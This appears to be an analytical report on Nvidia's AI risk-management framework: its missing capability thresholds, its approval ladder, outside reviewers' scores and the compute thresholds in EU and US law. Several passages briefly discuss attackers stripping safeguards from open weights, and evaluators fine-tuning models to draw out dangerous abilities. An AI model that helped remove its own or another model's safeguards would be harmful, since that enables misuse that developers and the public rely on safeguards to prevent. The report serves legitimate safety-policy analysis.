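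OpenAI was judging its own product, and it compared gpt-oss with a model that newer ones have since surpassed. But OpenAI tested the right thing for an open-weight release, because a conventional safety test would have measured the refusals of a version that a determined attacker would never use.

The result doesn't automatically apply to Nemotron. Nemotron 3 Super was already slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120B in March 2026, and Ultra is much larger. Nvidia would have to run its own test, which would use different data and might have a different outcome. Such a test would also cover people who retrain the models with other software, whereas the framework's planned limits apply to retraining with Nvidia's own software.

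Even a good worst-case test can become outdated, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. In a harmless example from December, Scale AI trained Lightning to search the web and gather evidence over many steps. The agent scored 7 to 11 points above the released model on each of four research benchmarks. If Nvidia had tested Lightning's research ability only at its August release, it would have underestimated what the model could do four months later. A sensible worst-case test would leave a margin for later improvements.

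## How reviewers judged the thresholds

Nvidia's framework sets no benchmark result or hazard score at which a model would be too dangerous to release. Without such limits, testing cannot settle whether a release is safe. Two outside groups have compared the framework with those of eleven other companies, and both found that it lacks thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

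The more detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Stelling and colleagues published it in December 2025 and later revised some of the figures. They scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul commitments, using 65 criteria that adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally:

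- **Risk identification:** how the company works out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model is near the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards the company uses, and how it knows that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions and who checks them.

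A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100 percent if its treatment is exemplary. A score of 25 percent means a partial treatment with few details, and 50 percent means a structured approach with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than statements that a company "may consider" something.

One researcher drafted the governance scores, another drafted the rest, and two more checked them all. For each score, Stelling and colleagues published the passages they relied on, their reasons and a suggested improvement. They read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers.

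### Nvidia's results

| | Nvidia | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 16% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| **Risk identification** | 14% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 11% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| **Risk treatment** | 14% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| **Risk governance** | 23% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Nvidia tied with xAI for eighth place. It beat the median only in the governance group, helped by the highest risk culture score of any company. It did worst in analysis and evaluation, the group that covers thresholds, and only Naver and Cohere scored lower there.

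Every company scored low, and Nvidia was slightly below the middle of the group. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion, which was 54 percent.

### No stated limit on risk

A risk tolerance is the most risk a developer will accept. A complete one specifies both a severity and a probability, such as no more than one chance in a million per year that a model contributes to a thousand deaths. If a company doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders can only infer it from what the company releases.

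Nvidia scored 3 percent for risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found no stated tolerance, but gave a little credit for the sentence that links Nvidia's risk levels to a "maximum permissible harm". They say Nvidia could easily state a tolerance by naming the highest residual score it would accept. But they consider such a number rather abstract, and would prefer a stated probability of a certain number of deaths or amount of economic damage. This would also make up for the fact that Nvidia's hazard formula doesn't include the number of victims.

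Other companies did little better, though xAI and OpenAI, unlike Nvidia, have said publicly roughly how severe an outcome they have in mind. For misuse, xAI specifies more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gives the probability it would accept, and all twelve companies scored zero on whether they express a tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

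This gap has little effect on the overall score. Meta got 75 percent for describing its risk tolerance in words, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. If Nvidia had scored 75 percent instead of 10, its overall score would have risen by only about 1.5 points, so the reasons behind the individual scores are more useful than the total.

### Measurements without a required response

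Nobody can observe a one-in-a-million risk directly, so a company needs measurements that stand in for it. Stelling and colleagues look for two kinds, which together should form a rule. A "key risk indicator" measures how dangerous a model is, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work.

For example, a company might decide that if a model helps novices complete half the steps of a practice laboratory task, its safeguards must block more than 99 percent of attempts to get past them. If the company can't make the safeguards that strong, it stops work on the model until it can. It should also explain why meeting this rule would keep the risk within its tolerance.

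The table shows how Nvidia did on the main parts of this test:

| What the reviewers looked for | Score | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous level of ability, in words** | 10% | Nvidia names benchmarks but no result that would count as dangerous |
| **Dangerous level of ability, in numbers** | 0% | None given |
| **Required security for the weights, in words** | 25% | Nvidia promises "rigorous" security for frontier models without defining it |
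| **Required strength of safeguards against misuse, in words** | 10% | Nvidia lists ways to reduce hazards but not how far they must fall |
| **Either requirement, in numbers** | 0% | None given |
| **Explanation of why the rules keep risk acceptable** | 25% | Nvidia shows a hazard falling from 49 to 5 but not why 5 is acceptable |
| **Commitment to stop if safeguards fall short** | 25% | Nvidia would pause "when necessary" but doesn't explain when that is |

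The framework earned its 25 percent for security because Nvidia promises to restrict access to a frontier model's weights at first, which is the closest thing in the framework to an if-then rule. A dangerous model that trails the leader would not trigger the rule, because Nvidia's definition of a frontier model excludes it.

### A formula without scenarios

The reviewers call the hazard formula a "sophisticated quantitative scoring framework" and commend Nvidia for splitting severity into parts and including observability. Nvidia scored 50 percent for putting severe and probable risks first, tied with Microsoft and behind only Cohere. But the reviewers object that the formula doesn't seem to be connected to any scenario of how harm would happen.

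In one such scenario from Meta's framework, an attacker uses AI to take over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. The AI breaks in, finds sensitive data, copies it out, gains wider access and moves to other machines. Meta says this could become possible if a model can solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional, which evaluators can test. xAI similarly breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps.

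An Nvidia team can give cyber offence a frequency from 1 to 4 without writing down any attack scenario. Two teams could then give different scores because they had different attacks in mind. Scenarios would also help teams choose controls. For example, spreading disinformation requires someone to write the articles, create accounts and reach an audience. If creating accounts is the hardest step, a model that writes better articles adds less danger than it seems to, and filtering its prompts also reduces the danger by less.

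Nvidia scored zero on whether it has a precise method for building scenarios, and 25 percent on whether it publishes them. It received partial credit because the formula and the preliminary assessment require at least some thought about how harm could come about. In their summary of Nvidia, Stelling and colleagues list a "robust risk modeling methodology" as a strength and "lacking risk modeling" as a weakness. The detailed scores support the criticism, and the praise makes sense only as a description of the formula.

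The reviewers also criticized how Nvidia chose its four frontier hazards. The list omits loss of control and automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of more capable models. Nvidia gives no reason for leaving out either, and the reviewers gave it 10 percent for justifying its exclusions.

Nvidia's search for unfamiliar dangers also scored 10 percent, although no company did better. Its experts probe models for harmful, biased or disallowed output, which are all known problems. Volunteers contribute new attacks to its model scanner, garak, but Stelling and colleagues wanted qualified outsiders to look for new kinds of harm.

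### Safeguard scores for a company that publishes weights

Many of the treatment criteria suit a company that keeps its weights private. Nvidia's highest safeguard score was 30 percent, for security against theft, ahead of Google DeepMind's 25 percent and Meta's 10 percent. Nvidia earned that score with measures such as isolated storage and programs to detect untrustworthy insiders, although Stelling and colleagues note that "extreme isolation" has no technical definition. These measures protect Nemotron only until Nvidia publishes the weights.

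Nvidia's zero on another criterion is much more serious. This criterion requires evaluators to try as hard as a likely attacker to get dangerous help from a model, for instance by retraining it or testing a version that never refuses. Four other companies also scored zero, while OpenAI scored 90 percent. The reviewers found no mention in Nvidia's framework of retraining models for evaluation, how much computing power evaluators would use, or what happens if an attacker has the weights.

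An attacker would have to steal most developers' model weights, but anyone can download those of Nvidia's open Nemotron models. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is the kind of evidence needed to meet this criterion.

### METR's checklist

METR compared the same twelve frameworks in December 2025 without scoring them. It recorded which of nine common elements each one contains:

| Element | In Nvidia's framework? | Companies that have it |
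|---|---|---|
| **Capability thresholds** | No | 9 |
| **Security for model weights** | Yes | 11 |
| **Safeguards at deployment** | Yes | 12 |
| **Conditions for halting deployment** | No | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting development** | Yes | 8 |
| **Tests that draw out a model's full abilities** | No | 7 |
| **Timing and frequency of tests** | No | 9 |
| **Accountability** | Yes | 12 |
| **A process for updating the framework** | Yes | 12 |

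Nvidia and Naver have five elements each, and only Cohere has fewer, with four. Six companies have all nine.

Nvidia's framework puts more emphasis on conditions for halting development than on conditions for halting deployment. Because Nvidia publishes open weights and can't recall them after release, it needs the deployment conditions more.

Nvidia writes that developers should stress-test frontier models at "a relatively high frequency" but doesn't specify an interval. Naver, a smaller developer, promises tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

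METR's checklist records whether a framework contains an element, not how strong it is. Nvidia therefore gets the same credit for halting development as Meta, which promises to stop if it can't reduce a critical risk. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 50 percent for its commitment to stop and Nvidia 25 percent. Both groups found thresholds missing from Nvidia's framework, so the finding is unlikely to be a product of one group's scoring method. But because they read the same document, their agreement isn't evidence about Nvidia's conduct.

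METR offers a partial explanation for the gaps, noting that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains, while other companies concentrate on catastrophes. A framework that also has to cover products such as a hospital's instrument detector will spend less space on biological weapons.

### An index without Nvidia

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known ranking of AI companies on safety, does not include Nvidia. Published in July, it grades nine companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all released open-weight models. Anthropic came first with a C+, and Mistral, which developed the base model for Nemotron 4 with Nvidia, came last with an F.

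The omission is unfortunate because the index covers practice as well as documents. A panel of seven experts considers test results, incidents and company surveys. One indicator, how well a developer protects safeguards from fine-tuning, would have been a useful test for Nemotron. The panel's criticisms of other companies also resemble those of Nvidia's framework. The Future of Life Institute writes that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack "quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

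### Amazon's threshold for weapons

Amazon is a useful comparison because it also sells computing power to other AI developers. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, a model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its expert-level instruction gives a non-expert enough "material uplift" to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Uplift is improvement over what people could do with other publicly available research and tools. Evaluators can measure it in a controlled trial with and without the model.

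If a model crosses the threshold, Amazon promises to prevent users from drawing out the dangerous ability. It also promises to prevent unauthorised access to the weights and guardrails, because an attacker with that access could remove the guardrails.

Under Nvidia's rules, a new general-purpose Nemotron model would probably be at MR5 already, and it would stay there even if evaluators ran such a trial and found material uplift. After such a finding, the team would score the hazard, choose controls and record the residual risk. A committee would have to approve the assessment, but the framework does not specify which result should lead to a refusal.

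Amazon's reason for protecting model weights applies more strongly to Nvidia, because anyone can remove the guardrails from a model whose weights are published. In practice, a comparable threshold would be the point at which Nvidia stopped publishing weights. Reaching it would be a bigger loss for Nvidia than for a company that only sells access to its models, which can add safeguards and keep selling.

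Amazon's threshold has faults too. Amazon doesn't specify how much uplift is "material", and Stelling and colleagues gave it only 25 percent for numerical thresholds. Because the threshold compares a model with public tools, it rises as those tools improve. A capable Nemotron release could become one of those tools, and a new Amazon model offering the same help would then provide no uplift. But Amazon has named a harm, a type of user and an experiment, so an outsider could run the experiment and dispute the result.

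### How much weight the criticism deserves

Small differences in the SaferAI scores, such as the two-point gap between Nvidia and the median, mean little. Nvidia is listed at 15 percent for its risk indicators as a group, but the published component scores and weights give 5.5 percent. Using the lower figure would take about two points off its score for analysis and evaluation and half a point off its total. Nvidia scores zero for how often it tests its models, although the explanation mentions "partial credit". One passage also gives the peer ceiling as 51 percent instead of 54. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. None of this changes the finding that Nvidia states no threshold.

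A more basic limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they score promises rather than practice. Nvidia may have strict internal limits that it doesn't publish, in which case its score is too low. The score may also be too high. Nvidia got 50 percent for sharing evaluation results, partly because it promised to record them in its model cards. But it has done less than it promised, since the cards for Ultra and Lightning lack risk levels and hazard scores.

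The standard is also deliberately demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it "aspirational" because AI companies have had far less time than airlines or nuclear operators to develop their methods. Their results suggest that some of the missing methods may not exist yet. The peer ceiling is 39 percent for analysis and evaluation, compared with 75 percent for governance, where companies can adopt practices from banks and other established industries. It would be unfair to expect Nvidia alone to calculate the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic.

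That excuse applies to precise probabilities but not to thresholds described in words, which nine of the twelve companies have. Those companies' standards have shifted, however. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous level, and the later version drops the number. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Nvidia could therefore catch up with its competitors partly because their commitments are getting weaker.

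In Nvidia's framework, Simkin and colleagues write that the company's wide range of products makes "rigid, one-size-fits-all frameworks impractical", and that they prefer oversight and "adaptive risk management". This variety is a good reason to treat a shop's stock monitor differently from a surgical tool, but it doesn't justify having no threshold for help with weapons, because a nerve agent is equally deadly whichever product helped someone make it. Microsoft and Amazon also sell a wide range of products, and both have capability thresholds. Nvidia could keep its flexible process for ordinary hazards and set fixed limits only for the four frontier hazards it has already named.

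## Who can stop a release, inside Nvidia and by law

Nvidia's framework sets no limit at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so the outcome depends on who decides. Simkin and colleagues assign that decision according to a product's risk level, which is rated from MR1 to MR5 during design.

### The approval ladder

| Risk level | What the engineers do | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|
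| **MR1 and MR2** | Document the evaluation results | Nobody |
| **MR3** | Document the results and the safeguards, for periodic review | Nobody |
| **MR4** | Complete a detailed assessment | The business unit leader |
| **MR5** | Complete a detailed assessment | An independent committee, "e.g. NVIDIA's AI ethics committee" |

The biggest step is from MR3 to MR4, because below MR4 the framework requires engineers to keep records but not to get anyone's permission. A hospital's surgical-instrument detector, at MR3, gets periodic reviews, but Simkin and colleagues don't specify who does them or whether the reviewer can order changes. If the same team adapted a product for military use, the product would rise to MR4 and need a business unit leader's approval before its next release.

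Nvidia publishes so many products that it needs some way to sort them. In its sustainability report for fiscal year 2026, Nvidia says it publishes nearly one new model or dataset a day on Hugging Face. A committee that had to study each one would either delay harmless products or approve everything without much thought.

A model's initial rating determines what approval it needs, but the framework doesn't name anyone who has to confirm that rating. Nemotron 3 Ultra could plausibly be rated anywhere from MR2 to MR5. The framework would require no approval at MR2 or MR3, while at MR5 a committee would have to approve the model.

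### From the committee to the head of the business

When a team lowers a product from MR5 to MR4 by restricting its use, the committee no longer has to approve the product, and the decision passes to the head of the business that ships it.

If the committee doubted that a general-purpose assistant for insurance companies was safe, the team could restrict the assistant to sorting claims and rate it MR4. The business unit leader could then approve it, even if the committee thought users would easily get around the restriction. The framework does not require the committee to agree to the lower rating.

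It is reasonable to hand the decision to the business unit leader, who probably knows the customers better than a committee does. An assistant that can only sort claims is also less dangerous than one that will attempt anything. The leader has a reason to be careful, since a product that harms customers will cost the business money. That reason is weaker for deliberate misuse, because the victims of a cyberattack are usually not the customers who bought the model. The leader also has sales targets and launch dates to meet, which create pressure to approve a release.

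Nvidia could keep most of the benefit by having the committee approve the restriction itself. Once the committee was satisfied that the restriction worked, the business unit leader could approve later versions.

The exception should not apply to downloadable models, so if Nvidia rated Ultra at MR5, a committee should have approved its release. The model card doesn't list a risk level, so a customer can't tell whether the framework required that approval.

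### What Nvidia has published about the decision-makers

The sustainability report, which links to the framework, describes several people and groups who might have a say:

| Person or group | Published role | Published membership |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Ethics Committee** | Advises on the development of generative AI | Staff from engineering, business, research, public policy and legal |
| **Head of AI & Legal Ethics** | Leads Nvidia's work on trustworthy AI | One person, not named in the report |
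| **Product and risk teams** | Support that work alongside engineers and security staff | Not described |
| **Compliance Committee** | Oversees complaints about breaches of law or company policy | Chief financial officer and the heads of operations and human resources |

Nvidia calls the AI Ethics Committee "internal", so "independent" in the framework can mean independent of the team that built the product but not of the company. Some members come from the business side, and Nvidia doesn't say whether they step aside when their own unit's product is under review. The report's description of the committee leaves out its members' names, how many there are, how they vote and whom the committee reports to.

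The committee's powers are also uncertain. According to the framework, it can approve MR5 products, which implies that it can refuse them. The sustainability report mentions only that it "advises", and managers can normally ignore advice. Both descriptions would be accurate if the committee usually advises but has a binding vote at MR5. Alternatively, business leaders may treat its view as one consideration among several.

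Its published scope doesn't cover everything at MR5 either. For example, the shop-entry monitor that acts without approval is at MR5, but it doesn't have to use generative AI. The framework's "e.g." would allow another committee to review the monitor, but Simkin and colleagues don't name one.

The Head of AI & Legal Ethics is probably Nikki Pope, one of the framework's four authors. Nvidia's staff profile, *Nikki Pope*, says Pope is in-house counsel and leads the company's Trustworthy AI initiative. Pope previously ran the High Tech Law Institute at Santa Clara University and came to the subject through research on algorithms courts use to decide bail and sentences. A lawyer is likely to be less bound by sales targets than a business unit leader. But in-house lawyers usually advise managers, who then make the decision, so the job title doesn't show that its holder can block a launch.

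Simkin and colleagues make the strongest claim about the risk teams, writing that separate teams have the "authority and expertise to intervene" in development schedules, launch decisions and strategic planning. An intervention could be a binding veto, a delay for more tests or an objection in a meeting. The difference matters most when a risk team wants to stop a product that the business unit leader wants to ship, and the framework has no rule for settling that disagreement.

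The most concrete controls in the sustainability report are administrative. Before any commercial or noncommercial release, models have to meet requirements and datasets have to go through an approval process. A dashboard shows how many of the essential steps a team has completed. Nvidia has worked with an outside law firm to identify legal obligations automatically when a team adds a model to the company's internal inventory.

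Even a product at MR1 has to pass these checks, although the framework requires no approval at that level. The checks should catch a missing model card or a dataset that Nvidia has no right to use. They would catch a dangerous ability only if the requirements include a test for one and define a failing result, and the report's summary mentions neither.

### No pause or refusal on record

Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Neither the framework nor the sustainability report's account of trustworthy AI gives an example of a model that Nvidia paused, refused to release or withdrew because of its risks.

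Nvidia may have refused a release without saying so, since companies rarely announce products they decided not to launch. A risk team may also have persuaded engineers to fix a problem before anyone had to refuse a release, or Nvidia may not have built a model that deserved a refusal. But without an example of a refusal, outsiders can't tell whether the committee reviews products strictly or approves whatever it receives.

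Nvidia could provide better evidence without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many products reached MR4 and MR5 each year, how many of those reviewers sent back for changes, and how many they rejected. It could also report how many products moved from MR5 to MR4, which would show how often the decision passed from a committee to a business unit leader.

### A strong risk culture without a clear final decision

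In their comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia 23 percent for risk governance, slightly above the median of 20 percent. They divided governance into six groups of criteria:

| Group | Share of the governance score | Nvidia's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-making** | 25% | 44% |
| **Advice and challenge** | 20% | 35% |
| **Audit** | 20% | 0% |
| **Oversight by the board or another body** | 20% | 0% |
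| **Culture** | 10% | 37% |
| **Transparency** | 5% | 37% |

Nvidia got 75 percent on three individual criteria, which together account for about two-fifths of its governance score:

- **Risk culture.** Simkin and colleagues describe training, open discussion of ethics and interviews in which engineers can point out early signs of danger. No other company scored as high.
- **Tracking of hazards.** Nvidia keeps a repository of possible hazards and links them to the parts of a product they affect. Only OpenAI scored as high.
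- **Escalation after an incident.** Nvidia plans safety drills, warnings to other developers and a return to earlier versions of a model.

Nvidia also scored 50 percent for having a central risk function, the highest of the twelve companies, because it has separate risk teams. But Stelling and colleagues concluded that no company has a central function that coordinates all its risk management, and they noted that the exact roles of Nvidia's teams are unclear.

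Nvidia scored zero for a management risk committee, an executive risk officer, internal audit, external audit and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. Most of the twelve companies also scored zero for a management risk committee, and seven did for internal audit.

A company can do well on culture and badly on the rest because these criteria concern different stages of a decision. Suppose an engineer notices that a new model is unexpectedly good at finding security flaws. In a company with a good risk culture, the engineer mentions it in an interview, and the risk team hears about it within days. The risk team recommends a delay, but the business unit leader has promised the model to customers next week. Training and open discussion helped the risk team learn of the problem, but they don't determine whether the risk team or the business unit leader gets the final say.

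OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, sets out a clearer arrangement. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and can do so without the group, so the system is not necessarily strict. A board committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it. An outsider can therefore follow a disagreement from one stage to the next and see who has the last word. OpenAI scored 35 percent for governance.

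Nvidia has rules for who approves a product at each level. It scored 50 percent for its protocols on whether to proceed, while six companies scored 75 percent. Nvidia's rules would be much clearer if the framework specified whether anyone, including the chief executive, can overrule the committee at MR5.

Nvidia's score of 10 percent for encouraging staff to speak up is probably unfairly low. Stelling and colleagues based it only on the framework, which mentions "communication channels" but no protection for the people who use them. But Nvidia has a policy against retaliation and a hotline, run by an outside company, where anyone can report a concern anonymously. Microsoft scored 75 percent for a framework that describes similar protections. If Nvidia had the same score, its governance total would rise by about two points.

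The hotline also gives employees an indirect route to the board, because the Compliance Committee handles complaints and a board committee oversees the Compliance Committee. An engineer could report that a team had skipped a required assessment. It would be harder to report a team that had followed every rule but still planned to release something dangerous, because that would not obviously violate any policy.

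Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Proxy filing summary* (2026) lists three board committees, for audit, pay, and nominations and corporate governance, but none dedicated to AI risk. The governance committee comes closest because it oversees human rights policy, and a company assessment in fiscal year 2025 identified responsible product development and use as two of Nvidia's main human rights risks. That gives the board a reason to ask about dangerous models, but it doesn't show that directors review individual releases.

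### How much compute Ultra's training took

Outside rules matter more if nobody inside Nvidia clearly has final authority over a release. The EU and California both impose duties on developers of the largest models, which they identify by the amount of computation used in training. Neither requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

A common estimate of training compute is:

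**Operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For a mixture of experts such as Ultra, only the active parameters count, because the others aren't used for that token.

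Nvidia's technical report on Ultra lists 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of pre-training text. The estimate is therefore 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 550 billion parameters would give a figure ten times too high, well above the EU's threshold.

| Threshold | Operations | Ultra's pre-training as a share | Tokens at which Ultra would reach it |
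|---|---|---|---|
| **EU presumption of systemic risk** | 10²⁵ | 66% | About 30 trillion |
| **California's definition of a frontier model** | 10²⁶ | 6.6% | About 300 trillion |

Ultra is clearly below California's threshold. Whether it is below the EU's is less certain, because the estimate leaves out all the work after the main training run, and the EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Nvidia trained Ultra to handle longer texts, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models for it to learn from. Other models also generated some of the pre-training text.

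For the total to reach 10²⁵, this additional work would have to take about half as much compute as the pre-training. In reinforcement learning, Ultra writes an answer and then learns from it, which takes about eight operations per active parameter for each token. Nvidia would have needed nearly 8 trillion such tokens to make up the difference through reinforcement learning alone. That seems like a lot for post-training, so Ultra is probably below the threshold, but an exact answer would require Nvidia's records.

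A larger successor trained on the same 20 trillion tokens would cross the EU's threshold at about 83 billion active parameters and California's at about 830 billion.

Nvidia's efficient training methods don't lower the count of training operations. Nvidia trained most of Ultra in a four-bit number format, which makes each operation less demanding on hardware. But California counts every "integer or floating-point" operation, regardless of how many bits it uses.

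### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have duties on transparency and copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is relevant only to models with systemic risk.

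On 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Nvidia. xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way. Nvidia reports that in fiscal year 2026 it published several general-purpose models that comply with the Act's transparency requirements, with technical documents, model cards and information about training data. Those requirements oblige Nvidia to inform customers and regulators about a model, but not to show that the model's risks are acceptable.

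If a Nemotron model did count as a systemic risk, the current framework would fall well short of the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document based mainly on the safety chapter, and also on California's law. METR warns that it may not fully comply with either, but it gives a good idea of what Nvidia would have to add:

| Subject | METR's example | Nvidia's framework |
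|---|---|---|
| **Risks to assess every time** | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Lists discrimination at scale in place of loss of control |
| **Levels of dangerous ability** | Defined for each risk, with at least one beyond the developer's current models | None |
| **Full reassessment** | At least every six months for the most capable model, with some exceptions | Periodic, with no interval |
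| **Outside evaluators** | Have access to versions with few safeguards | Not mentioned |
| **Responsibility** | Assigned for oversight, ownership, support and assurance | Approvers at MR4 and MR5, with no rule for disagreements |

The row on responsibility is the most relevant to who can stop a release. A company following the example would have to separate the people who own a risk from those who oversee them and those who check their work. At Nvidia, this could mean that a business unit leader owned a product's risk but could not accept it alone.

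Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That could end European access to a model on Nvidia's servers, but if Nvidia has already released the weights, it could only stop Nvidia from distributing more copies.

Nemotron 4 may also raise the question of which company is its provider, because Nvidia plans to build it on a base model that it developed with Mistral, which has signed the code. Under Commission guidelines that METR quotes, later training by a model's provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. If Mistral is the provider of the base model and Nvidia trains it further for itself, Nvidia might become the provider of a new model. The two companies would have to settle this before release if the base model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

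### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the newer bill's approach "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the law counts a company as a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

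Nvidia's revenue is several hundred times the law's threshold, but Ultra doesn't make the company a frontier developer, because Ultra's pre-training used only about a fifteenth of the required compute. Starting a training run large enough to meet the compute threshold would bring Nvidia under the full law, even if the company had not decided to release the model.

The duties would then be as follows:

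- **Publish a framework and follow it.** According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website, comply with it and review it at least once a year.
- **Report before release.** Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as Nelson Mullins explains in *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*. Deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so it covers open weights.
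- **Report to the state.** Large frontier developers must send summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk to California's emergency management agency.

Nvidia does not appear to have published a framework under SB 53, and it doesn't have to, based on the figures for Ultra. Its existing risk framework dates from before the law took effect, and the company presents it as a description of its own process, not as a legal filing.

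If Nvidia came under the law, the state's attorney general could enforce its promises by seeking a civil penalty, which Stelling and colleagues put at up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Nvidia takes in that much revenue in about two and a half minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably be a stronger deterrent, especially if its customers included banks and governments.

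Enforcement would also depend on how precise the promises are. A regulator could easily check whether Naver ran its tests on the fixed schedule it promises. Nvidia promises to be able to pause development "when necessary", so the attorney general would have to prove that a pause was necessary, and the framework gives no criteria for deciding this. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules therefore gives them a reason to write vague ones. California limits this problem by requiring frameworks to cover particular subjects, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

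### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ operations as its main test of a frontier model, so Ultra's pre-training is as far below the threshold in New York as in California. A future Nemotron model that crossed the threshold in one state would probably cross it in both.

The 2026 federal arrangement for testing advanced models is voluntary, so Nvidia is formally free to decline to take part or to release a model despite a worrying result. If it submitted a Nemotron model, it would need the results before publishing the weights, because it could not recall the weights afterwards.
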